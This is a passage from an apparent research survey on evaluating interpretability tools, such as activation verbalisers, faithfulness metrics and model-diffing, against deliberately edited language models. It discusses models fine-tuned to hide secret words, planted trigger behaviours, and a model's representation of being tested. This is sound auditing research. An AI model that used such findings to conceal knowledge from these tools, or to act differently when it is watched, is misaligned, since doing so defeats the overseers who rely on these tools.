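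*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials without steering, in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept. The open models that had seemed to detect injections often classified these trials as injections too, even when they could choose "manipulated prompt" as an answer. This again suggests that they respond to anything unusual.

Detecting an injected vector involves more than a push towards answering "yes", at least in Gemma 3 27B. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found many features whose activity rises steadily with the strength of the injection. These features suppress a smaller group, called gates, that promote the answer "no". Gates are most active without an injection and become less active as the vector grows in either direction. Restoring the gates to their no-injection activity during an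 injection cut the detection rate from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. A tester who kept only the features whose activity rises with injection strength would have discarded the gates.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested whether eight open models with up to 15 billion weights could report injections. Their answers separated real interventions from shams no better than chance. In Qwen2.5-7B, the yes-or-no answer never changed, but the model's stated confidence in it was lower after a real intervention. A graded report can therefore change in response to an edit even when a yes-or-no report does not change.

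### Controls at every dose

These experiments point to three controls for any tool whose report grows with the strength of an edit.

Unrelated questions reveal a general bias in the reports. For a steered model, some should have the same framing as the real question, such as whether another model has received an injection. For a probe or a verbaliser, the equivalent is to run the tool on items that the edit does not affect.

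**Wrong-concept vectors** test whether the report depends on which concept was injected. The tester injects "ocean" and checks whether the score for "bread" rises. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) describes, in its discussion, a variant for models that report on themselves. The tester tells the model that some trials contain thoughts about one concept, then injects a different one. A model that was only guessing from the prompt should lean towards "no".

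**Random vectors of equal size** show how much of the report comes from disturbance alone. In Lindsey's experiment, Opus 4.1 detected random vectors only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, which is two to four times the strengths that worked best. Even at that length, it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials. A model can also report concept vectors more often than random ones without being able to identify the concept. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), a version of Qwen that also processes images reported 61 per cent of concept injections and 9 per cent of random ones, but named the right concept in only 3.3 per cent of trials.

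Edits of the same size can also damage the model by different amounts. At α = 3, Yap's vector for tool use was 12.8 times the typical size of the activations, and the model still called tools in 74 per cent of tasks. The vector for deference was smaller, at 10.2 times the typical size, but the model stopped calling tools altogether. Ferrara recommends matching random vectors to the real edit by how much they disrupt the model's later computation, but achieved this for only one of the eight models. If an exact match is impossible, the tester can run random vectors at several sizes and compare the real edit with those that change the model's predictions on unaffected items by a similar amount.

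## Does the report change when the model's reason changes but its answer does not?

Detecting a tool that uses only a model's answers requires two models that give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are equal throughout a dataset. The models f(x) = 5x₁ and g(x) = 5x₂ give identical outputs on that dataset, but f uses only x₁ and g uses only x₂. A correct gradient tool reports (5, 0) for f and (0, 5) for g. A tool that uses only these outputs must return the same report for both models, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

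*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that two trained models may also behave identically even though one reasons soundly and the other relies on brittle shortcuts.

### Two edited models and one question

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses answer-matched models to study the explanations that language models write for their own answers. An explanation is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. Researchers have proposed several metrics for scoring faithfulness automatically, and the paper's framework, Causal Diagnosticity, tests whether they work.

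They edit one copy of a model to hold that Rihanna is a researcher and another copy to hold that she is a lawyer. Both copies should answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?". The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is faithful to one copy and unfaithful to the other, and the reverse is true of the explanation that mentions a lawyer. A good metric F, applied to the researcher copy, should score the researcher explanation higher. Over n such pairs, the metric's diagnosticity is

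D(F) = (1/n) Σ dᵢ

where dᵢ is 1 if the faithful explanation scores higher, 0.5 if the two tie, and 0 if the unfaithful one scores higher. A metric that is right on 60 pairs out of 100, tied on 20 and wrong on 20 has a diagnosticity of 0.7. Random scores give 0.5 on average, but so does a metric that gives every explanation the same score.

The four tasks range from a single fact to several steps of reasoning:

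| Task | Question | One model holds | The other model holds | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactCheck | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer | No |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to what? | Paris is the capital of France | Lyon is the capital, and Paris is a city in France | France |
| Object Counting | How many of these are fruits: countertop, grape, kiwi fruit? | The usual categories | A countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture | 2 |
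| Multi-hop | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has 7? | Baldwin has 3 | Baldwin has 4 | No |

In the Analogy task, both models encode Paris as a city in France, so an explanation based on that fact could be faithful to either. Only the model with the altered capital gives a clear test, because the explanation that Paris is the capital is unfaithful to it. Analogy and Object Counting have 1,000 questions each, and Multi-hop has 200.

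### Six metrics and their scores

Zaman and Srivastava wrote most of the explanations from templates, or had another language model write them, to make sure that each one mentioned the edited fact. They then inserted these explanations as if the model had produced them. Four of the metrics damage or reword an explanation that comes before the answer and measure how far the probability of the answer falls:

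- Early Answering keeps only the first third of the explanation.
- Filler Tokens replaces every character with three dots.
- Adding Mistakes swaps a word for its opposite.
- Paraphrasing rewords the explanation. Here a fall counts against the explanation, because its meaning should not have changed.

In one example, the question is whether Satchel Paige plays baseball. The model gives "no" a probability of 0.96 after an explanation that he plays hurling, but 0.05 when the explanation is cut to "Satchel Paige profess", so the Early Answering score is 0.91.

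The other two metrics work differently. Simulatability measures whether the explanation helps a smaller language model predict the answer. CC-SHAP uses SHAP to compare the words in the prompt that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. It has two rows below because it also works on explanations given after the answer. Each cell shows the diagnosticity for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B:

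| Metric | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP (before the answer) | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
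| CC-SHAP (after the answer) | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that Filler Tokens is the most reliable metric overall. These figures come from the version of their paper published in November 2025. In an earlier version, no metric beat 0.5 on every task and model, and Paraphrasing was the most reliable. Gemma's score for Filler Tokens on FactCheck rose from 0.28 in that version to 0.89 in the published one. The earlier version apparently gave no credit for ties, since Simulatability scored about 0.01 there. But counting each tie as half could have raised 0.28 to 0.64 at most, so something else must have changed too. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava warn that the results depend heavily on whether a metric uses the signed change in probability or its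 absolute size.

### How far the result depends on the set-up

For their main results, Zaman and Srivastava edited the models in context, putting the new fact in the prompt and leaving the weights unchanged. They also repeated three of the tasks on Qwen with MEMIT, which writes facts into the weights. With MEMIT, Filler Tokens scored 0.50 on FactCheck, 0.77 on Analogy and 0.50 on Object Counting.

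The edits themselves may explain the fall on FactCheck. Zaman and Srivastava counted an edit as successful if the faithful one of the two explanations had the lower perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model. By this measure, MEMIT did much worse than the prompt on FactCheck but better on Object Counting, where Filler Tokens still fell from 0.63 to 0.50. Zaman and Srivastava report no significant difference between the editing methods outside FactCheck, but with 1,000 questions the sampling error in such a difference is only about 0.02.

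Filler Tokens also did poorly when Qwen wrote its own explanations, scoring between 0.49 and 0.53 on the four tasks. On Analogy and Object Counting, those explanations often failed to mention the edited fact, so some of the pairs may not have contained a faithful explanation. With the instruction-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 7B, Filler Tokens scored 0.58 on FactCheck instead of 0.83. Its lead in the main table is therefore weak evidence that it would pick out the faithful explanation on another model or after another kind of edit.

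### Do facts in the prompt change the model's reasoning?

The prompt tells the model to acknowledge the new facts and "use them to answer the question". The faithful explanation repeats a fact from the prompt, and the unfaithful one contradicts it. A program that picked the explanation that shared more words with the prompt would do very well on FactCheck without examining the model.

The perplexity check has the same weakness. On FactCheck the faithful explanation had lower perplexity in nearly every pair, but a sentence generally has lower perplexity when it follows similar text. If perplexity were a metric, its diagnosticity would be close to 1, higher than that of any metric in the table. On Analogy the faithful explanation had lower perplexity in fewer than half of the pairs, and Zaman and Srivastava call their in-context results for that task unreliable.

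Agreement with the prompt may also account for the success of Filler Tokens. In a variant of this metric, a single group of three dots replaces the whole explanation. Write p(ε) for the probability of the answer after explanation ε, and p(…) for its probability after the dots. The difference between the scores of the faithful explanation ε₁ and the unfaithful one ε₂ is

[p(ε₁) − p(…)] − [p(ε₂) − p(…)] = p(ε₁) − p(ε₂)

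The dots cancel out if the model favours the same answer after both explanations. The variant then only checks which explanation makes the model more confident. It raised Qwen's score on FactCheck from 0.83 to 0.95. As the formula predicts, Qwen's score was the same to three decimal places when stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks replaced the dots. A model may be more confident after an explanation that matches its prompt, regardless of the reasoning it would have used on its own.

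There is also direct evidence that models treat facts in a prompt differently from facts they have learned. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* tested an ordinary Qwen3-8B with a false fact in a marked part of its prompt. The model acted on the fact without citing the prompt in only 9 per cent of replies to simple questions. After training on documents about 10,000 other false facts, it did so in 86 per cent. A refinement of the logit lens, applied to the ordinary model's middle layers, produced words such as "false" and "incorrect" more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it did not. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that prompted models often gave up a false fact when challenged.

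If the researcher copy answers "no" because it was prompted to assume that Rihanna is a researcher, the explanation that calls her a researcher is incomplete but still closer to the truth than the one that calls her a lawyer, so the pair is still a fair test. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2026) makes a related point about tests that plant a hint in the prompt, which is that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. But suppose the model answers "no" only because the prompt gives Rihanna some job other than singing. Then neither explanation is more faithful, and the label is wrong.

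On Multi-hop and Object Counting, the shared answer is also the answer the model should give without any edit, so a model that ignored the edit would still appear to pass. A third edit, such as changing Baldwin's number of children to 9, can help detect this. The answer should then become "yes", and if it doesn't, the model isn't using that fact. The tester should also check that the answers match. In one published Multi-hop example, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.59 when asked whether P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book was *The Hunger Games*, directly after an explanation that he died 30 years before it was published.

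### From testing metrics to testing tools

Causal Diagnosticity evaluates the metrics used to grade explanations, so its scores don't measure how well any interpretability tool describes a model. Most of the six metrics also use only the model's inputs and outputs. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) proposes a metric that swaps activations between runs of the model and so uses its internal computations, but Zaman and Srivastava did not include it.

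To test a tool directly with the same pairs of models, the tester runs it on both copies while they answer the question about Rihanna, and checks whether the report mentions a researcher for one copy and a lawyer for the other. A tool that reads only the answer "no" gives the same report both times, so it is right about at most one copy in each pair.

However, the copies give matching answers only to that one question. If the tool can also be run on prompts about what Rihanna does for a living, it can use the answers to tell the copies apart. The tester must either restrict the tool to the matched question or make the copies' answers match on every prompt the tool can use. Matching every answer is rarely possible with factual edits.

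Editing the prompt creates another problem for tools that read activations. The activations may carry the word "researcher" simply because it appears in the prompt. Editing the weights avoids this, since both copies of the model then receive the same text. If the edit has to be in the prompt, both prompts can contain both words. For example, one might state that Rihanna is a researcher and Adele is a lawyer, and the other might swap their professions. A tool that only detects which words are present would then give the same report for both prompts.

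### Comparing models that are equally accurate

A tester can also start from models that already perform equally well and look for differences in how they work. Machine-learning researchers call such a collection a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Spieker and colleagues tested their five metamorphic relations on two such sets, one for house prices and one for wine quality, with 50 test inputs each. The table shows how often each relation failed:

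| Relation | Houses, SHAP | Houses, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the top-scoring input moves the prediction more than changing the lowest-scoring one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| If two models share a top input, changing it moves both predictions in the same direction | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| If two models have different top inputs, each reacts more strongly to its own than the other model does | 76% | 72% | 66% | Too few cases |
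| Changing an input that scores near zero has little effect on the prediction or the explanation | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Changing each of the top two inputs moves the prediction in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The relation about different top inputs comes closest to the test with Rihanna, because it applies when a tool gives different reports on two equally accurate models. It requires a condition to hold for each model. If each condition had an independent 50 per cent chance of holding, the relation would fail in 75 per cent of cases. SHAP failed it in 76 per cent of cases on the housing data, which is about what chance would produce. But the relation applied to only 10 per cent of the comparisons there, and all 16 housing models used gradient boosting, so they may have worked in similar ways.

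These relations can also fail when the tool is correct. For example, f(x) = 5x₁ + 4x₂ and g(x) = 6x₁ + 7x₂ could be equally accurate if other, correlated inputs compensated for the difference. The top input is x₁ for f and x₂ for g, but g reacts more strongly than f to both inputs, so the relation fails.

A further disadvantage of SHAP is that it gives each input a share of the gap between this prediction and the average prediction, which does not measure how strongly the prediction reacts to a change. For the model 3x₁ + 2x₂, with independent inputs that average zero, the SHAP scores at the point (0.1, 1) are 0.3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. Raising x₁ by 1 raises the prediction by 3, while raising x₂ by 1 raises it by 2. The scores are correct by SHAP's definition, but they break the relation about the highest and lowest scores, because the input with the lower score moves the prediction more.

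Spieker and colleagues say their method tests consistency, not correctness, so it could not settle whether LIME's near-identical reports on the wine models were right. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without interpreting either one. A tester could use it to find pairs of models whose interpretations differ, but would then be using one interpretability tool to evaluate another.

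It is safer to create the difference deliberately by training each model without a different input. Because the 11 wine inputs are correlated, a model may do nearly as well without one of them. The tester can train one model without the input that LIME ranks first and another without some other input, then keep the pair only if their errors are similar. The tester then runs LIME on all 11 inputs for both models, each of which ignores the input it was trained without. A correct report gives that input a score of about zero. If LIME still ranks the same input first for the model trained without it, the similarity between the reports comes from the tool and not from the models.

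## Do tools that describe activations in words report the edited model's knowledge or their own?

Suppose an engineer edits a model so that it says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then gives one of its activations to a verbaliser, a language model that describes activations in words. Most verbalisers start as copies of the model they describe, and a copy made before the edit still stores the fact that the tower is in Paris. If the activation reveals that the text mentions the Eiffel Tower, the verbaliser can answer "Paris" without detecting where the edited model places it. On the unedited model, the same answer would have looked like a success even if it came from the verbaliser's own knowledge.

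A verbaliser's answer can come from the model under study (the target), the target's input text, the verbaliser's own memory or a new inference by the verbaliser. Anthropic's introduction to Activation Oracles, one family of verbalisers, gives the example of a model that represents several facts about a user but not the conclusion that the user is Irish. A verbaliser might infer this itself and report it as the model's conclusion.

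### From an activation to a sentence

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, requires no training. A researcher runs the target model on a text, copies the activation at one token, and inserts it into a second model as that model processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The second model, often the target itself, then continues the prompt.

LatentQA trains the second model for this task. Each training example includes activations from a conversation and a question about the instructions the target was following, such as what tone to adopt. The researchers know the instructions, so they know the correct answers.

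Activation Oracles use a wider range of training tasks. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained LoRA adapters on copies of several models with about a million examples. Some 64,000 were LatentQA questions, 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive, and 600,000 asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. For their open models, they add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h at a placeholder token near the start of the network:

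h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Dividing by |v| keeps the activation's direction but discards its length. When a tester gives the oracle the difference between the edited and original models' activations, a small difference reaches it as strongly as a large one, so the size no longer indicates the dose. The slight side effects of a sham edit also reach the oracle at full strength, and it may describe them as if they were important.

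Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, don't need questions and answers for training. Instead, one model describes an activation in words, and training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start both models as copies of the target model and first train them on summaries in which Claude guesses what a model might be thinking about as it reads a text. After training, the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals.

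The tools' descriptions are more reliable about themes than details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more often true.

### Answers that need only the input text

Some standard tests of verbalisers don't require activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, used six kinds of fact from earlier evaluations, such as a country's currency. As a control, they gave a language model the target's input text and the question, but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the control answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly, a LatentQA reader also scored 64 per cent, and Patchscopes scored 38 per cent. With Ministral 8B, the control scored 68 per cent, LatentQA 61 per cent and Patchscopes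 27 per cent.

To test whether a verbaliser could recover the text from the activations, they also trained a network to reconstruct the input and gave its reconstructions to an ordinary Llama model. This did at least as well as the LatentQA reader on four of the six kinds of fact, including currencies (82 per cent against 79), but worse on athletes' sports and playing positions. Reconstructing the text could explain much of verbalisers' success on these questions, though the experiment does not establish that they work this way.

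### Facts about invented people

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a collection of facts about people who do not exist. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The researchers fine-tuned the target on generated biographies and interviews, but did not show them to the verbaliser. They made three versions:

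- In the original version, the attributes fit the stereotypes associated with each person's name.
- In the shuffled version, the same attributes are redistributed among the people, so a name no longer helps.
- In the fantasy version, both the names and the attributes are invented.

Averaged over the six attributes, accuracy for Llama was:

| Version | Text only, no activations | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
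|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.2% | 22.7% | 32.7% |
| Shuffled | 1.2% | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| Fantasy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The LatentQA reader beat the text-only control on the original version, but Li and colleagues attribute this at least partly to its shorter answers, because they checked only the first 20 tokens of each answer. Shuffling the facts removed nearly all of its success. Given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, the verbaliser gave answers that matched the original attributes better than the ones that model had learned. For example, if shuffling had paired an Italian name with sushi, the verbaliser might still have answered "pizza".

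Patchscopes kept some accuracy after shuffling, mostly on sports and board games. The researchers inserted each activation at every layer of the verbaliser in turn and counted a success if any output contained the right answer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so Patchscopes had 32 chances per activation to produce the right answer.

Li and colleagues then taught the verbaliser a fantasy dataset with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute. They tested it both on a target that had learned the facts and on one that had not:

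| Which model had learned the facts? | Patchscopes | LatentQA reader |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0% | 0% |
| Target and verbaliser | 35% | 24% |
| Verbaliser only | 37% | 27% |

These are averages over the six attributes, and the top row comes from the earlier fantasy dataset, which had more possible answers. The edit teaches the target the facts, moving it from the bottom row to the middle one. If the verbaliser tracked this edit, its accuracy should have risen, but it fell slightly.

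Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbaliser would have scored zero on a target that knew nothing. That standard is too strict for this dataset. With ten equally common answers, one guess is right 10 per cent of the time, and at least one of 32 independent guesses is right 97 per cent of the time. Some of the accuracy in the bottom row may therefore come from luck rather than memory. Luck would not explain why the target's knowledge made no visible difference, although the two experiments may have tested different people.

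The facts may also have been hard to find in the activations. A linear probe trained on the target's activations scored only 18 to 38 per cent on people who were not in its training data.

Karvonen and colleagues got somewhat better results with Activation Oracles on their own 100-person shuffled version. They gave the fine-tuned target a prompt such as "My name is Maria Silva", passed its activations to an oracle made from the original model, and asked for the person's favourite food. Accuracy on three open models was about 14 per cent, against about 5 per cent for an untrained verbaliser. Training also teaches an oracle to answer questions directly, which may account for part of the gain. On Claude Haiku 3.5 the oracle scored 35 per cent, but the differences between trained and untrained verbalisers were within the margin of error.

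The targets answered more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about the people correctly, but did little better than chance when the researchers rephrased them as yes-or-no questions. A low score for the oracle can therefore result from the target's own unreliable knowledge rather than from a flaw in the oracle.

### Secret words in fine-tuned models

Verbalisers do better with models trained to play Taboo, a game in which the model hints at a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues tested an oracle on 20 versions of Gemma 2, each with its own word. The oracle had never received activations from a fine-tuned model, and the prompts did not contain the word. It named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability tool. It also scored 59 per cent at recovering a hidden instruction from another model, but the prompt contained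 that instruction in encoded form, so the test does not rule out that the oracle was reading the input.

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) came closer to an ideal edit test in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned four models to hide a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow"), making 12 edited models, and applied the original models' verbalisers unchanged. The descriptions named the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions.

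The researchers then looked only at positions where the three edited versions of a model had received exactly the same text:

| Model | Descriptions naming the model's own word | Descriptions naming either of the other two words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.2% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5% | 0.3% |

The text and the verbaliser are the same for all three versions, so the difference must come from the activations. Each edited model also serves as a sham edit for the other two, because it had the same kind of training with a different word. This is strong evidence that the verbaliser tracks one kind of edit, though it comes from only three words.

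Without this comparison, words that a verbaliser often produces for any model can be mistaken for findings about the edited one. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of a Taboo model and used a frozen verbaliser to describe the difference. It recovered most of the 20 secret words. But it also mentioned "book" frequently for every model, and "song" to a lesser extent, so its mention of "book" for the model that hides "book" is not evidence that its descriptions follow the edit.

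The verbaliser responds to the content of a difference. In another experiment, Blasi Núñez and colleagues combined activations from single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman". At the most informative position, the descriptions included the expected fourth word 80 to 87 per cent of the time and almost never included the subtracted word. A verbaliser that only listed every concept in its input would not treat the subtracted word differently. Association with the added words could explain some of the answers, but when the researchers kept only the analogies in which the third word's activation never produced the answer by itself, the combined activation still produced it 77 to 82 per cent of the time.

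Good reconstruction is a weaker check. Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared how far fine-tuning moved the activations with the typical spread between neutral prompts:

shift = (mean squared distance between the edited and original activations) / (variance of the original activations)

For the Taboo models, the median shift on neutral prompts was between 0.09 and 0.18. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders leave 20 to 40 per cent of the variance unexplained, so an autoencoder of that quality could completely fail to capture such an edit and still seem to work well.

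Poor reconstruction is a useful warning, though. Autoencoders for the smaller models rebuilt the Taboo models' activations about as well as they rebuilt the original models', or better. For Llama, the variance explained fell by 24 to 39 percentage points on prompts about the game. The Qwen autoencoder became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version of the model trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code.

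Researchers who steer a model also know which way the tool's descriptions should change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Claude Opus 4.6 towards and away from its representation of being tested. In all six evaluations they tried, descriptions that mentioned testing became more common when they steered towards it and less common when they steered away, even where the model wrote nothing about being tested. But the steered model wrote new responses, so the descriptions may partly reflect changes in the text. Running the steered model on a fixed transcript would remove that possibility.

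A tester also needs to know which individual answers to trust. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the problems of current oracles. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence was not a useful guide to whether it had named the right secret word. For free-text answers, the best-calibrated measure of confidence was agreement between 20 sampled answers. If the tester can list the possible words, scoring each one directly works better, with higher accuracy on all four oracles tested. Neither method shows whether an answer came from the activations, since a verbaliser could give the same answer from its own memory 20 times.

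### Why secret words may be easier to read

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, and no study has yet varied them one at a time.

The verbaliser's vocabulary partly explains these results. A verbaliser already has the word "moon" in its vocabulary and only has to detect that it matters to this model. With the fantasy facts, it would have to produce a name it had never encountered, so its zero score is weak evidence about whether it could report a new fact made of familiar words. Vocabulary cannot explain the low scores on the shuffled facts, because those foods and sports were already in the verbaliser's vocabulary.

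What the target model is doing when its activations are read may matter more. A model reading "My name is Maria Silva" does not need to retrieve Maria's favourite food, whereas a Taboo model has to use its secret word to come up with a hint. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that an ordinary oracle named the word 93 per cent of the time when it read Taboo models that gave hints freely, while they were giving hints. With a version of the logit lens, the word was harder to detect when the models were refusing to reveal it or answering unrelated requests.

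But active use cannot be the whole explanation, because Blasi Núñez and colleagues recovered secret words most often from tokens that came before the user's message, when the model had no hint to prepare. Training on a single word may leave a trace of it in almost all of the model's activations. In Karvonen and colleagues' PersonaQA experiment, by contrast, each target model had learned 600 facts, six about each of 100 people, and the activation had to contain the right fact about the person named.

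Li and colleagues also tested different tools, Patchscopes and LatentQA rather than Activation Oracles or natural language autoencoders. In PersonaQA, a tool can also guess from stereotypes about the names, whereas nothing in a Taboo prompt suggests "moon".

A tester could separate these explanations by teaching one target some facts made of familiar words and others made of invented words, then running it on two prompts. One prompt would only introduce Maria, and the other would stop at "Maria's favourite game is". If the verbaliser reported the familiar facts only on the second prompt, its success would depend on the target actively using them. That success would not show that the verbaliser can read stored knowledge, because the activations at the end of the second prompt may already contain the answer the target is about to give. The tester could also run both prompts on the unedited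 target to measure how often the verbaliser guesses correctly when the target has not been taught the facts.

A verbaliser can also get the answer from its starting weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned about an invented Oxford study from synthetic documents, and their verbaliser's descriptions sometimes named the study. The researchers had left the documents out of the autoencoder's training data, but they had started the autoencoder from the edited model, and they acknowledge that its weights contained implicit knowledge of the documents. This resembles the PersonaQA experiment in which both models had learned the facts.

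Descriptions from autoencoders trained at a later layer did not mention the study's central idea, biases in the models that score Claude's answers during training. This suggests that the descriptions depended on the activations, because the verbaliser's own memory should have been available at either layer. Starting the verbaliser from the unedited model would be a stronger test.

### Oracles that learn to overlook a word

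Retraining an oracle on the edited model might seem the obvious way to improve it. Bersia and Gaintseva tested this with Qwen3-8B and five secret words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the Taboo models, using the same general questions each time. For Taboo models that gave hints freely and had trained only on the game, the results were:

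| Source of the oracle's training activations | Names the exact word | Names the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| Model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

Training an oracle on any Taboo model reduced its accuracy by at least 23 percentage points, and training it on a model with the same word reduced accuracy by a further 36 points. This word-specific loss also appeared when one model hid both "leaf" and "moon". An oracle trained on a "leaf" model assigned a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse requests for the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

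The information seems to survive inside the oracle. A linear probe on the specialised oracle's activations still identified the secret word far better than chance, but the logit lens ranked the word poorly in the later layers. Removing the oracle's adapter from layers 18 to 23 restored the word's probability most consistently. The probe might have detected which fine-tuned model the activations came from rather than the word, so the logit lens and the adapter experiment are better evidence that the oracle suppresses the word itself.

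A likely cause is that the word was present in almost all of the oracle's training activations but was never the right answer to a training question. Ignoring it would have helped the oracle answer. Bersia and Gaintseva report that every oracle began as the ordinary Qwen3-8B, so the specialised oracles should not have inherited the Taboo models' training to avoid the word.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues got the opposite result when they rewarded a natural language autoencoder for naming the secret word. After training on differences from six Taboo models, the Qwen verbaliser named the secret words of seven other models in 35.8 per cent of descriptions, up from 9.2 per cent. It still seldom named another model's word. The same training helped much less on Gemma, where the rate rose from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent. Further training on edited models therefore does not always harm the tool, and its effect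 may depend on whether it rewards the tool for reporting what the edit added.

This is a reason to start edit tests with a frozen verbaliser. Refitting a sparse autoencoder mainly adds noise, but refitting a verbaliser can remove the finding the tester is looking for. If the frozen verbaliser fits the edited model too poorly, the tester can train a new one on several models with different edits and check whether it misses a particular edit more often when that edit was in its training data.

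### Asking the edited model to describe its own change

Diff Interpretation Tuning, which Avichal Goel and colleagues introduced in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), works with changes in weights instead of individual activations. Researchers make many fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a known change, and train one additional adapter that makes any of the copies describe how it differs from the original. If BA is the change and B′A′ is the describing adapter, the model that writes the report has the weights

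W + BA + B′A′

Every copy uses the same describing adapter, so differences between their reports on the same question must come from BA. This setup avoids the mismatch in PersonaQA because the model that writes the report has itself learned the new facts.

It also means that the edit changes both the model under study and the model that writes the report, so the tool is never frozen. If BA damages the model's ability to write or trains it to conceal something, the report may be wrong even though the describing adapter is unchanged. A failed report therefore does not show whether the adapter missed the edit or the edit disrupted the reporting.

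The method also depends on labelled examples. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues criticise supervised tools in general for this, including those that predict the behaviour of a LoRA adapter, because researchers can train them only where the right answer is known and must hope that they generalise to other cases. For instance, a describing adapter trained on hidden topics might describe every change as a hidden topic. A tester can check for this by attaching it to the unedited model, where it should report no change, and to models given sham edits that teach them facts they already knew.

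## Can tools find a behaviour that was trained in on purpose?

Researchers often test interpretability tools by planting a behaviour in a model through training, so that they know what the tool should find. For example, the model might flatter every user, or mention whales whenever a prompt contains a secret phrase. The researchers give the tool the edited model, and sometimes the original, but not the training data.

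A tool can succeed in such a test in three ways. Suppose the planted behaviour is to give only praise to researchers from Anthropic. The tool detects a difference if its report on the edited model differs from its report on the original. It identifies the right difference if the report mentions praise and Anthropic. It helps an investigator if people with the report work out the behaviour more often than people without it. A tool can do one of these without the others. Its report may change only because of the style of the training text. An investigator may misread a correct report, or may have already found the behaviour by chatting to the model.

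*Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes AI agents that compared a model trained to have a secret behaviour with the original model. The agents found differences, but not the intended behaviour. The post argues that the problem was the trained model, not the agents.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a tool called the Activation Difference Lens. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens. For each position j they compute

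δⱼ = (average activation in the fine-tuned model) − (average activation in the original model)

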